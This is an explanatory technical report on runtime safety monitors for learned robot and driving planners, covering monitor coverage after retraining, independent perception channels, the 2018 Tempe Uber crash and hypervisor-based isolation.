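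All these monitors mainly predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. An arm moving a box on schedule could swing towards a worker's head without triggering the progress probe. None of the tasks described in the three papers involves a person in the robot's path. To estimate the conditional miss probability for people, researchers would have to put people or realistic dummies in the scene and count how often the monitor fails to stop the robot in time when the policy moves towards them.

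## How retraining the planner changes what the monitor catches

A monitor can depend on the planner even if the two share no sensor, model or computer, because the planner's errors decide which situations the monitor has to handle. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor uses only a laser scanner near the floor, and the planner uses only cameras. The scanner nearly always detects a worker standing in the open, but it usually misses one who leans over a pallet into the arm's path. Its coverage, the share of demands in which it prevents the harm, therefore depends on how often the planner makes each error. (Coverage is one minus the conditional miss probability.)

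In this example, the scanner prevents 99% of accidents with people in the open and 20% of those with people leaning over pallets. Over a long period, the planner makes 90 errors involving people in the open and 10 involving people leaning over. Coverage is 91%, and about nine accidents happen. Retraining then cuts the errors in the open to 10, but errors with people leaning over rise to 14. The planner now makes 76% fewer errors, yet coverage drops to 53% and about 11 accidents happen. If the errors with people leaning over had stayed at 10, coverage would still have fallen, to about 60%, but there would have been slightly fewer accidents than before retraining.

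### A simulated car at five stages of training

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a simulated car. Its planner was a single neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which means improving by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They saved the network at five stages of training. The monitor used no machine learning and relied on a lidar that the planner did not use. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the distance was too short.

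The researchers combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios. At each stage of training, the planner first drove every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed each run that ended in a crash, this time with the monitor. It could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because earlier braking might have kept the car from ever meeting the hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the braking prevented.

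The table compares the two best planners, from stages 2 and 5. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
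| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 planner crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 planner when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the monitor. This happened because training mostly removed errors the monitor was good at catching. In the lightest traffic, the planner's entire improvement came from crashes the monitor would have prevented anyway. These fell from 0.38 per kilometre at stage 2 to about 0.17 at stage 5, while the crashes the monitor missed stayed at about 0.12.

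An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it was the same at stage 5 would predict an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low.

More training did not always have this effect. Between stages 1 and 2, the planner's own crash rate in the lightest traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre while coverage stayed at 0.76. The car was safer with the monitor than without it at every stage.

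Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was immature, and even the best version crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres without the monitor. They followed only one course of training. Each traffic level had 600 runs with at most one crash each, so the 4% rise in the lightest traffic could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop in coverage.

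The replay method also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, which at ten steps per second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. On a real road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had already explained why this could happen. They extended the difficulty models for independently written programs to pairs in which one component does the work and another checks it. They also noted that engineers argue over N-version programming but readily accept a separate checker, partly because the checker is simpler and does a different job.

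The monitor judges the planner's output as well as the situation. Two planners can respond differently to the same scene, so the monitor may catch one planner's error and miss the other's. Popov and Strigini conclude that the monitor's coverage cannot be defined without specifying the planner, or a population of possible planners.

Let θ(x) be the probability that the planner errs in scene x, and C(x) the monitor's coverage of those errors. Averaging over all scenes gives:

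Pr(planner errs and monitor misses) = mean of θ × (1 − mean of C) − covariance of θ and C

If the monitor does worst in the scenes where the planner errs most, the covariance is negative and joint failures are more common than the two averages suggest. Suppose that in 99% of scenes the planner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of erring and the monitor catches 99% of the errors. In the other 1%, the planner has a 1 in 10 chance of erring and the monitor catches half. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.6 joint failures per 100,000 scenes, but the true figure is about 50. With other numbers the covariance could be positive, so an estimate that leaves it out may be too low or too high and can't be assumed to be cautious.

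A change that corrects some of a component's failures and introduces no new ones is the only kind certain to help regardless of what the other component does. A programmer who fixes one line of code can sometimes show that the fix meets this condition. Retraining changes many of a network's weights at once, so a new version may fail in scenes that the old one handled.

The theory also implies limits on what engineers can learn by injecting artificial faults. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger dose of the same radiation should produce the same mix of faults. Injected design faults, however, may not match the mix of real ones. For example, a monitor might catch every jerk that testers add to a robot arm's commands and still miss the smooth motion of a planner that has not recognised a person.

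### Training with the monitor in the loop

Terrosi and colleagues left open whether coverage would fall further if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the planner. Most related experiments use safety filters, which replace an unsafe command with a nearby safe one instead of stopping the robot.

A planner trained behind a filter may never encounter the results of its own mistakes. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn that such a planner can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. They propose reducing the planner's reward whenever the filter corrects its actions, with larger penalties for larger corrections.

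In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested both the problem and a similar remedy on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts. The last column is the share of failures that the filter prevented, calculated from the other two columns.

| Training method | Success without filter | Success with filter | Failures prevented |
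|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 51.4% | not reported | |
| Penalty only | 91.9% | not reported | |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% | 98% |
| Filter and penalty | 92.7% | 99.0% | 86% |

The planner trained with only the filter did worse on its own than one that had never had a filter. Adding the penalty largely fixed this, but the share of failures the filter prevented fell from 98% to 86%. Success with the filter hardly changed, so the penalty mainly removed failures that the filter would have prevented, much as training did in the simulated car.

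Some developers use the filter only in training. *HULK* (2026) describes a humanoid trained with a filter and a penalty that are both removed afterward, and acknowledges that the resulting policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee. This may be a good way to train a planner, but it leaves the robot without a monitor.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the same filter on four planners that had been trained without it. The planners controlled simulated four-legged robots that tried to cross each other's goal line. A robot violated safety if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

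| How the planner learned to avoid violations | Games with a violation, no filter | Games with a violation, with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation ended the training game | 15.8% | 12.4% | 22% |
| Fixed penalty for each violation | 24.1% | 10.8% | 55% |
| Limit on violations, built into each update | 34.7% | 15.7% | 55% |
| Limit on violations, enforced by an adjustable penalty | 30.9% | 8.5% | 72% |

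The planner that was safest without the filter ranked third of the four for safety when all of them had it. The exact order is uncertain because the games with and without the filter were not matched pairs, and results varied by several percentage points between training runs. Still, the filter clearly helped some planners more than others.

The same experiment also supports training the planner with the filter. A fifth planner, trained this way, had violations in 10.0% of games, close to the best of the others. It won 76.5% of its games, while the other four won between 40% and 54% with the filter. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, the fifth planner had violations in 12.1% of games, while the others had them in at least 23% even with the filter. Wu and colleagues explain that the other planners kept proposing unsafe moves that the filter had to override.

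In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in two simple simulations. All runs were safe when the planner trained through a learned filter, compared with 97.5% and 98.4% when it did not. When they froze a finished filter and trained a new planner through it, 99.98% and 100% of runs were safe. A filter can therefore work well with a new planner, at least if that planner trains through it.

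*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for reusing a monitor. It proves that a perfect filter keeps the robot safe with any planner, provided the robot starts in a state from which it can stay safe. As long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same, developers could build such a filter once and use it with every later planner, and its coverage would be 100% whatever errors the planner made.

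Oh and colleagues trained planners with different safety filters on a simulated car that had to stay within walls and avoid pillars. One filter simulated each command and the braking that would follow, and allowed the command only if the car could stop safely. This filter allowed no violations during training, while a second, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some. The researchers recommend deploying each planner with the filter it was trained with.

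All these filters had accurate positions in the simulated comparisons, so the results show how planners adapt to corrections, not what happens when a monitor fails to detect a person. If the warehouse robot's scanner misses people who lean over pallets, a penalty based on its alerts won't train the planner to avoid those people. Training would then mainly correct errors that the scanner already catches, and coverage would probably fall. Developers could reduce this risk by basing the penalty on people's true positions in simulation instead of the monitor's alerts.

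### Testing each new planner with the monitor

An estimate of the monitor's coverage may no longer hold after any planner update, even if the monitor is unchanged. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system after each change to the learned component. Frequent planner updates therefore require a lot of testing, because each assessment needs many planner errors, and these are rare.

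*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a statistical way to reuse some evidence from an earlier version. The assessor states a few limited beliefs about the failure rate, such as 80% confidence that it is below one in 1,000, and about how the old and new rates are likely to be related. The method then finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. But the assessor still needs grounds for believing that the new version is no worse, and the simulated car shows that a better planner is not sufficient grounds for that belief.

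Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for testing a perception model and its monitor together. Each is an average over the test scenes:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the score that a perfect model would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
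- Availability cost is the task performance lost because of the monitor, for example through needless stops.

Safety gain and residual hazard can also describe a planner and its monitor. Assuming a perfect planner would never crash, the safety gain in the car simulation with twice as many vehicles fell from 0.52 to 0.31 crashes per kilometre between stages 2 and 5, while the residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Residual hazard is the better test of whether an update has made the robot less safe, because safety gain can also fall when the planner improves, and would be zero with a perfect planner.

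Safety gain is negative when a monitor causes more harm than it prevents. The scores can give more weight to serious errors, so that missing a pedestrian in the road counts for more than missing one on the pavement. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested.

A robot maker could run the old and new planners through the same simulated scenes with the same monitor, and compare the residual hazard for each type of error. Comparing only the totals could miss an increase in accidents with people leaning over pallets if other accidents fell by more.

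The maker can also reduce the retesting by identifying protection that works with any planner. If the scanner stops the robot in time for anything in its scanning plane, at every speed the drives allow, a new planner does not change that. The maker can then focus the retesting on people and objects outside the plane, where safety still depends on the planner.

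## Independent perception channels in automated driving

A driverless car can't stop for every nearby object the way a slow robot can, so its safety system needs a model of the scene nearly as good as the driving system's. Designers therefore have to decide whether the two systems should share one model.

### One scene model or two

In a fused design, the car combines data from its cameras, radar and lidar into a single model of the objects around it. Boschmann and Söffker, in *Complementary and situation sensitive object detection*, distinguish three ways to do this. Early fusion combines the raw measurements, middle fusion combines the features that each network computes from them, and late fusion combines the objects that each sensor's software has detected. In every case the planner receives one list of objects, and the whole car fails to account for any pedestrian missing from that list.

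In a separate-channel design, the cameras supply one complete scene model and the radar and lidar supply another. Each model has to be good enough for the car to drive, or at least stop, without the other. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the example of mud on the front camera. A fused system designed to use all three kinds of data may misread the scene without the camera, but a radar-lidar channel does not use the camera.

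Sensor fusion has an advantage when every sensor provides only weak evidence. A pedestrian on a dark road might produce a faint shape in the camera image and a handful of lidar points. A fused model can combine the two and detect a person, while separate channels might each filter out the evidence as noise. Separating the channels therefore provides independence but sacrifices some detection performance.

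Some designs keep each perception system's object list separate and compare the lists. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that checks whether a camera system and a lidar system report the same objects in the area the car is about to enter. The researchers tested it on a model car in a laboratory and did not report miss rates. The comparison can reveal that one system has missed a pedestrian, but if both miss the pedestrian, the lists agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

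### Mobileye's case for two channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, is the best-known advocate of separate perception channels. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines both systems, with the cameras as the primary system.

Mobileye says that if one channel fails, the car can continue on the other, while a car with low-level fusion would have to stop driving immediately. It also says that validating each software update takes tens of thousands of hours of driving data for a separate channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system.

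Weast, writing for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, calculates that if two channels are independent and each fails once in 10,000 hours, they fail together once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000).

This multiplication treats each hour as one trial in which a channel either works or fails, so it ignores how long a failure lasts. If each failure lasts a second, two independent channels would be down at the same time about once in 180 billion hours. If each lasts a day, perhaps because nobody notices a dirty sensor, they would overlap about once in two million hours. Detecting a failed channel quickly therefore makes simultaneous failures much rarer, even when the channels are fully independent.

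### Approximate independence

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present a version of Mobileye's argument that allows for some dependence between channels. Their target is at most one dangerous perception error per billion hours. Testing a complete system against that target would take more than a billion hours of driving, about as much as 3.3 million Americans do in a year.

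They propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. A subsystem can make two kinds of error. A miss treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a ghost treats a safe situation as dangerous. Two subsystems are approximately independent if:

Pr(both miss) ≤ c × Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses)

If c is 1, the subsystems miss together no more often than independent ones would, but they may do so a hundred times as often if c is 100.

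The vote misses only if at least two of the three subsystems miss. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, and each of the three possible pairs misses together with probability at most cp², the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². With c equal to 1 and a target of one in a billion, each subsystem can make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. The paper's estimate of roughly 100,000 hours of data comes from this figure.

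The required reliability rises only with the square root of c, so moderate dependence doesn't invalidate the argument. But c can easily become large. If two channels are independent in any given conditions, but all their misses happen in the same small share of driving, such as dense fog, then c is one divided by that share. The same happens with the easy and hard scenes in the example of two perception models.

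| Share of driving in which misses occur | c | Each channel may make each kind of error once in |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 77,000 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 775,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 7.7 million hours |

Even the last row requires about 1/130 of a billion hours of testing, but that is about a hundred times the figure that makes the approach attractive.

The larger problem is that testing each channel separately cannot determine c. Even if two channels always missed together, once in 77,000 hours on average, a joint test of that length would have more than a one in three chance of showing no joint miss. The saving in test driving therefore depends on a value of c that has to come from another source.

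### Cameras and lidar in the same fog

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive a low c from the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expect the errors to differ. In fog, a camera may miss an object, whereas a lidar may register a ghost because its light reflects off particles in the air. Since in their model they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not coincide.

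Fog droplets reflect some of a lidar's light back to the sensor, which can make it report objects that aren't there. They also weaken the light travelling to and from a real person. When visibility is 100 metres, roughly 5% of light survives 100 metres of fog. A lidar pulse travels that far to reach a pedestrian 50 metres away and return, so the lidar receives about a twentieth of the light it would in clear air. The camera loses contrast in the same fog, so both sensors are more likely to miss the pedestrian.

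Clothing can have a similar effect in clear weather. A person in dark clothes at night gives a camera little contrast, and some dark fabrics also reflect little of a lidar's light. Radar doesn't depend on light, which is a good reason to include it in the second channel, but people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a partial answer. In heavy fog, they expect an affected sensor such as the lidar to report that high speed would be dangerous, so the car slows down and has more time to stop. This should help in conditions the car can recognise, but not with the pedestrian in dark clothes on a clear night, because the car has no signal to slow down before it reaches them.

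### What dependence does to test effort

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues calculated how much test driving would be needed if sensors' errors were dependent. Four of the five researchers worked at or with Audi. Their example combines three identical sensors by majority vote, with a target of at most one dangerous perception error in ten million hours. They measure dependence with a correlation coefficient, which for rare errors nearly equals the probability that one sensor errs when another has.

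The table shows how long each sensor would have to run without an error to give 95% confidence that the target is met. The figures for correlations of 0.01 and 0.1 are calculated here from the study's formula.

| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free test driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 0.01 | 570,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 5 million hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

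The 40-hour figure is so small because the model divides time into steps of a twentieth of a second, and two independent sensors rarely err in the same step. The vote would meet the target even if each sensor made an error every 20 hours. Real errors often last longer than one step, as the researchers point out, so even independent sensors would probably need more than 40 hours of testing.

A correlation of 0.0001 means that when one sensor errs, another errs too only once in 10,000 times. That would be remarkably good for two perception systems, yet it raises the test effort almost 150-fold. At a correlation of 0.1, redundancy saves only about three-quarters of the testing that a single sensor would need. Berk and colleagues conclude that the problem becomes proving that the correlation is low, which they expect to take more test driving than validating the sensors themselves.

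These numbers come from a synthetic example, and the researchers consider them conservative in one respect because modern fusion algorithms probably outperform a majority vote. The table lacks a correlation between different kinds of sensor measured on real roads. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a follow-up paper by Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), argues that radar, cameras and lidar should be only weakly dependent because they use different physical principles, but lists the actual dependence as a question for future research.

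Boschmann and Söffker ran four trained lidar detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving data. PointPillar missed 3.6% of the cars, and all four detectors missed the same 2.5%. So when PointPillar missed a car, the other three all missed it too about 70% of the time. For pedestrians, the share was about 30%. The detectors used the same lidar data and training scenes, so this is close to a worst case for separate channels.

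In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment with synthetic digits, different views lowered the correlation, but not enough to greatly reduce the amount of test data needed. Neither experiment shows how often a camera and a lidar miss the same pedestrian.

### Fallback systems in cars on the road

TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes Mobileye Drive, the company's system for driverless taxis, as having independent sensing systems that run in parallel and check one another. It contrasts this design with Tesla's, which relies mainly on cameras and AI.

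Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described a broader set of backups in its 2021 safety report. A second computer runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Independent collision-avoidance systems also monitor the road immediately ahead of and behind the car, and can control the car if the main system doesn't respond to an object. The car also has backup braking, steering and power.

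A second computer doesn't help a camera-only car deal with glare from low sun, because both computers depend on the same camera images. Waymo's collision-avoidance backup more directly addresses the main system's failures to detect people, provided that it doesn't miss the same people.

Mobileye's system uses a detailed road map as well as cameras, radar and lidar, and its channels may share that map even though their sensors are separate. If both channels locate the car on the map, a wrong lane position could mislead both. A single planner that receives both scene models is another shared element. The 2017 paper addresses it separately from the argument about sensors, by imposing formal rules on safe distances and responses.

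### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added a self-driving system to the car, a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the crash in 2019.

Uber's system fused data from a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras into one scene model, and reported no sensor failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

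Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, even though she was walking steadily towards the car's path. Using three kinds of sensor did not prevent this error because it arose in the software that interpreted their combined data.

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for the first second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The system used the second to verify the hazard, and the human operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone. By then the system could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. It began to slow the car gently,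 and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Volvo's emergency braking had its own sensors and software and could have acted as a second channel, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber said in 2018 that this reduced "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Insurance Journal, *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash*, 2018). In 2019, it added that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the two systems were not compatible at the time (Streetsblog, *Report: Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash*, 2019).

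The incompatibility came from two shared elements:

- Uber's radars and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so either system could have misinterpreted the other's signals. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also gives the radars as the reason for switching off Volvo's system.
- Both systems sent commands to the same brake module, and Volvo had not designed it to decide which command took priority if both arrived together.

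Neither of these shared elements failed in the crash. They mattered because they prevented the two systems from running at the same time. Uber dealt with the conflict by turning one channel off, which removed the benefit of separate sensors and software. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on how the brake module should rank the commands, so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

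At the NTSB's request, Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed below 16 km/h before impact in the other three. These are a manufacturer's simulations of its own product, but they suggest the second channel would have had a good chance of saving her. In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" without fully replacing what Volvo's system could do.

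### More channels, more false stops

Fear of false alarms contributed to the one-second delay in Uber's system, and false alarms are also a problem for any car with two channels that can each brake. Suppose the channels err independently, and each misses one hazard in 1,000 and brakes falsely once in 1,000 hours. If either channel can stop the car, the car misses one hazard in a million but brakes falsely every 500 hours. If both must agree, false braking almost disappears, but the car misses one hazard in 500, which is worse than either channel alone.

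Dependence between the two channels makes the first arrangement less attractive. The car loses much of the extra protection, but false stops remain almost as frequent as with independent channels, unless the two channels also tend to detect the same nonexistent obstacles.

A third channel allows a compromise between misses and false detections. Berk and colleagues (2018) analyse rules under which the car accepts an object if a certain number of its sensors confirm it. The table applies their formulas to three independent sensors, with a target of one miss and one false detection per billion hours.

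| Sensors that must confirm an object | Each may miss an object once in | Each may report a false object once in |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.7 hours | 3 billion hours |
| Any two | 650 hours | 650 hours |
| All three | 3 billion hours | 2.7 hours |

Only the two-of-three rule gives requirements that test drives could realistically check, at about 1,000 hours per sensor if errors are independent. But the rule needs three systems that can each detect the same objects, and Mobileye currently describes two. Three sensors that each cover a different part of the scene would not meet this requirement.

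Researchers disagree about how much a false stop matters. Weast treats it mainly as a comfort problem, arguing that it causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count ghosts as a safety problem, because hard braking at high speed can cause a collision with the car behind. Their assumption is better for public roads, where many drivers follow too closely.

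A designer can make false alarms less disruptive by matching how hard the car brakes to the strength of the evidence. If only one channel reports a person, the car could slow down at once, then brake hard if the report persists or the other channel confirms it. Delaying hard braking lengthens the stopping distance when the lone report is correct, so the designer has to account for the delay when setting the safe speed.

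The warehouse robot can more easily let either channel stop it, because it moves slowly and usually has no traffic close behind. Its false stops mostly cause delays, but they can become a safety problem if they happen so often that the operator disables the channel causing them.

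## Running the monitor and the planner on one processor under a hypervisor

A planner and its monitor are not independent if they run on one computer, even if they have separate sensors. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor has its own laser scanner, but its software runs on the learned planner's SoC. A bug in the planner could overwrite the monitor's data, or the planner could keep the SoC so busy that the stop command comes late. A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, protects well against the overwriting but only partly against the delay.

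### How a hypervisor separates two systems

Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, and others run inside an ordinary operating system. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 studies of car software, reports that the first kind separates virtual machines more strongly. With the second kind, if the host operating system crashes, everything running on it can fail too.

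Robots and cars often use a static partitioning hypervisor, which assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each virtual machine at start-up and never reassigns them. On a chip with eight cores, for example, the monitor might get two cores, one gigabyte of memory and the scanner's network port, and the planner would get the rest. The planner can't take processor time from the monitor because it never runs on the monitor's cores.

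The processor's memory management unit enforces the division of memory. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and the unit translates each one in two stages:

1. The planner's software requests a virtual address.
2. The unit looks it up in a page table that the planner's own operating system maintains. The result is an address within the planner's virtual machine.
3. The unit looks up that address in a second-stage page table, which only the hypervisor can change, and finds the location in the physical memory.
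4. If the second table has no entry for the address, the processor blocks the access and hands control to the hypervisor.

The planner's second-stage table contains no entries for the monitor's private memory, so even a bug that corrupts the planner's entire operating system cannot reach the monitor's data.

Cameras, network cards and graphics processors can read and write memory without going through a processor core, so these page tables do not restrict their access. Without further protection, a faulty driver in the planner's virtual machine could make a network card overwrite the monitor's program with a packet. The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this by identifying the device behind each request and translating the address with tables that the hypervisor controls.

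### Isolation in space and in time

These mechanisms provide isolation in space, which *SP-IMPact* (Costa, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) defines as keeping one system's cores and memory inaccessible to the others. Isolation in time means that one system's work does not disrupt another's timing. It is much harder to achieve because the virtual machines still share a cache (a small, fast memory that holds recently used data), the bus and the main memory.

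Suppose the planner starts copying large camera images within its own memory. The copies fill the shared cache and push out the monitor's data, so the monitor has to fetch it again from the slower main memory. Its requests then queue behind the planner's in the memory controller. The monitor finishes late, even though the planner has not accessed the monitor's memory and the hypervisor has no violation to block.

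Costa and colleagues measured this effect on a ZCU104 development board with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores and a one-megabyte shared cache. One core ran Linux and a set of standard test programs. The other three ran a second virtual machine that wrote continuously to a cache-sized block of memory. One image-processing program took 4.37 milliseconds alone and 9.83 milliseconds with this interference, 2.25 times as long. Programs that used little memory hardly slowed down.

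A monitor that normally needs 40 milliseconds to evaluate a scan would need 90 if it slowed by the same factor. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 8 centimetres in the extra 50 milliseconds. The designer can allow for this in the protective distance, but only if 90 milliseconds is the longest the evaluation can take, which a test with one kind of interference does not establish.

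The IOMMU can also cause delays, because devices share its store of recent address translations. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) tested this on the same type of board, with one device making 16-byte transfers while eight other data channels competed for the store. The average transfer took 47% longer, and the worst delay was 1.79 times the normal maximum. With the IOMMU switched off, the same competing traffic added about 5%.

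The added delay was about 100 nanoseconds per transfer, regardless of size. It cut throughput by about a third for 16-byte transfers but only about 2% for four-kilobyte transfers. The delay would hardly affect a camera image or laser scan that arrives in large blocks, and it makes no practical difference to a single stop command. Contention in the cache and main memory is a greater concern for a monitor.

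### Cache colouring

One remedy is to divide the cache between the monitor and the planner. The address of a memory page determines where in the cache its data can go, and pages that compete for the same places are said to have the same colour. The hypervisor can give the monitor pages of some colours and the planner pages of the others, so that neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

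The method can slow programs down, because each virtual machine gets a smaller cache. The hypervisor on the ZCU104 board supports eight colours, each an eighth of the cache. With two colours and no interference, the image-processing program took 1.45 times as long as with the whole cache, and with five colours it took 1.18 times as long.

Under interference, cache colouring reduced the program's slowdown from 2.25 times to 1.80 with four colours and to 1.94 with two. Most of the delay remained. The two virtual machines no longer shared any part of the cache, but they still competed for the bus and main memory.

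### Limits on memory traffic

Memory-bandwidth reservation reduces competition for memory between the planner and the monitor by limiting how often the planner's cores may access it. *H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds this to the Bao hypervisor. The designer sets a virtual machine's budget of memory accesses and the period it covers, and the hypervisor divides the budget among that machine's cores. A counter in each core tracks its accesses and triggers an interrupt when the core has used up its share. The hypervisor then makes the core wait until a timer restores the budget at the end of the period.

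The researchers limited the interfering virtual machine on a ZCU104 board and measured the same image-processing program. The second column assumes each access moves 64 bytes, one cache line on these cores.

| Budget for the interfering machine | Greatest data rate | Program's running time compared with running alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accesses per 10 µs | 64 GB/s, in effect no limit | 2.3 times |
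| 100 accesses per 1 µs | 6.4 GB/s | 1.78 times |
| 100 accesses per 10 µs | 640 MB/s | 1.45 times |
| 50 accesses per 10 µs | 320 MB/s | close to 1 |
| 100 accesses per 1,000 µs | 6.4 MB/s | close to 1 |

Only the strictest budgets brought the program close to its normal speed. Oliveira and colleagues report an overhead of under 1% for the limited machine at periods of 2 microseconds or more, although they measured 2% at 2 microseconds. The overhead was 14.3% at 1 microsecond and below 1% by 10 microseconds.

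These percentages cover only the time spent on timer interrupts. They exclude the time a core waits after using up its budget, because the budget was switched off during the measurements. That waiting slows a planner more than the interrupts do. Suppose a neural network has to read 6 gigabytes of weights for each decision, from memory that delivers 273 gigabytes per second. Reading them takes at least 22 milliseconds. If the budget limits the planner to a tenth of the bandwidth, reading them takes at least 220 milliseconds, and the robot reacts more slowly.

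A slower planner may make more errors that the monitor has to catch. The designer can avoid some of the slowdown by choosing a monitor that needs little memory. A small program with a simple distance rule may fit almost entirely in its own part of the cache, so the planner can have a larger budget.

A fixed budget also limits how much a planner update can disturb the monitor. The updated planner cannot exceed its budget, so earlier timing tests of the monitor remain useful.

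H-MBR counts only memory accesses from processor cores. A learned planner probably causes most of its memory traffic through the graphics processor, and Oliveira and colleagues leave extending H-MBR to that traffic to future work. Some newer IOMMUs can limit or prioritise traffic from individual devices, so they could control the graphics processor's traffic instead. The researchers have not yet tested budgets together with cache colouring, so the published results do not show how much delay remains when a designer uses both.

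### Timing on a robot arm

Yen and colleagues also ran their industrial arm, which has a one-millisecond control cycle, with its controller isolated. The Jailhouse hypervisor gives the controller its own partition on a chip with four Cortex-A55 cores. They recorded ten minutes of operation without isolation, then replayed the same workload with it.

| Timing of the control cycle | Without isolation | With isolation |
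|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Largest error | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | none |
| Missed cycles | none | none |

The improvement matters for smooth motion but matters less for safety, because a person walks only half a millimetre in 321.5 microseconds. The researchers timed the controller that moves the arm, not a monitor that stops it. They also tested only one workload for ten minutes, which can't establish the longest possible delay.

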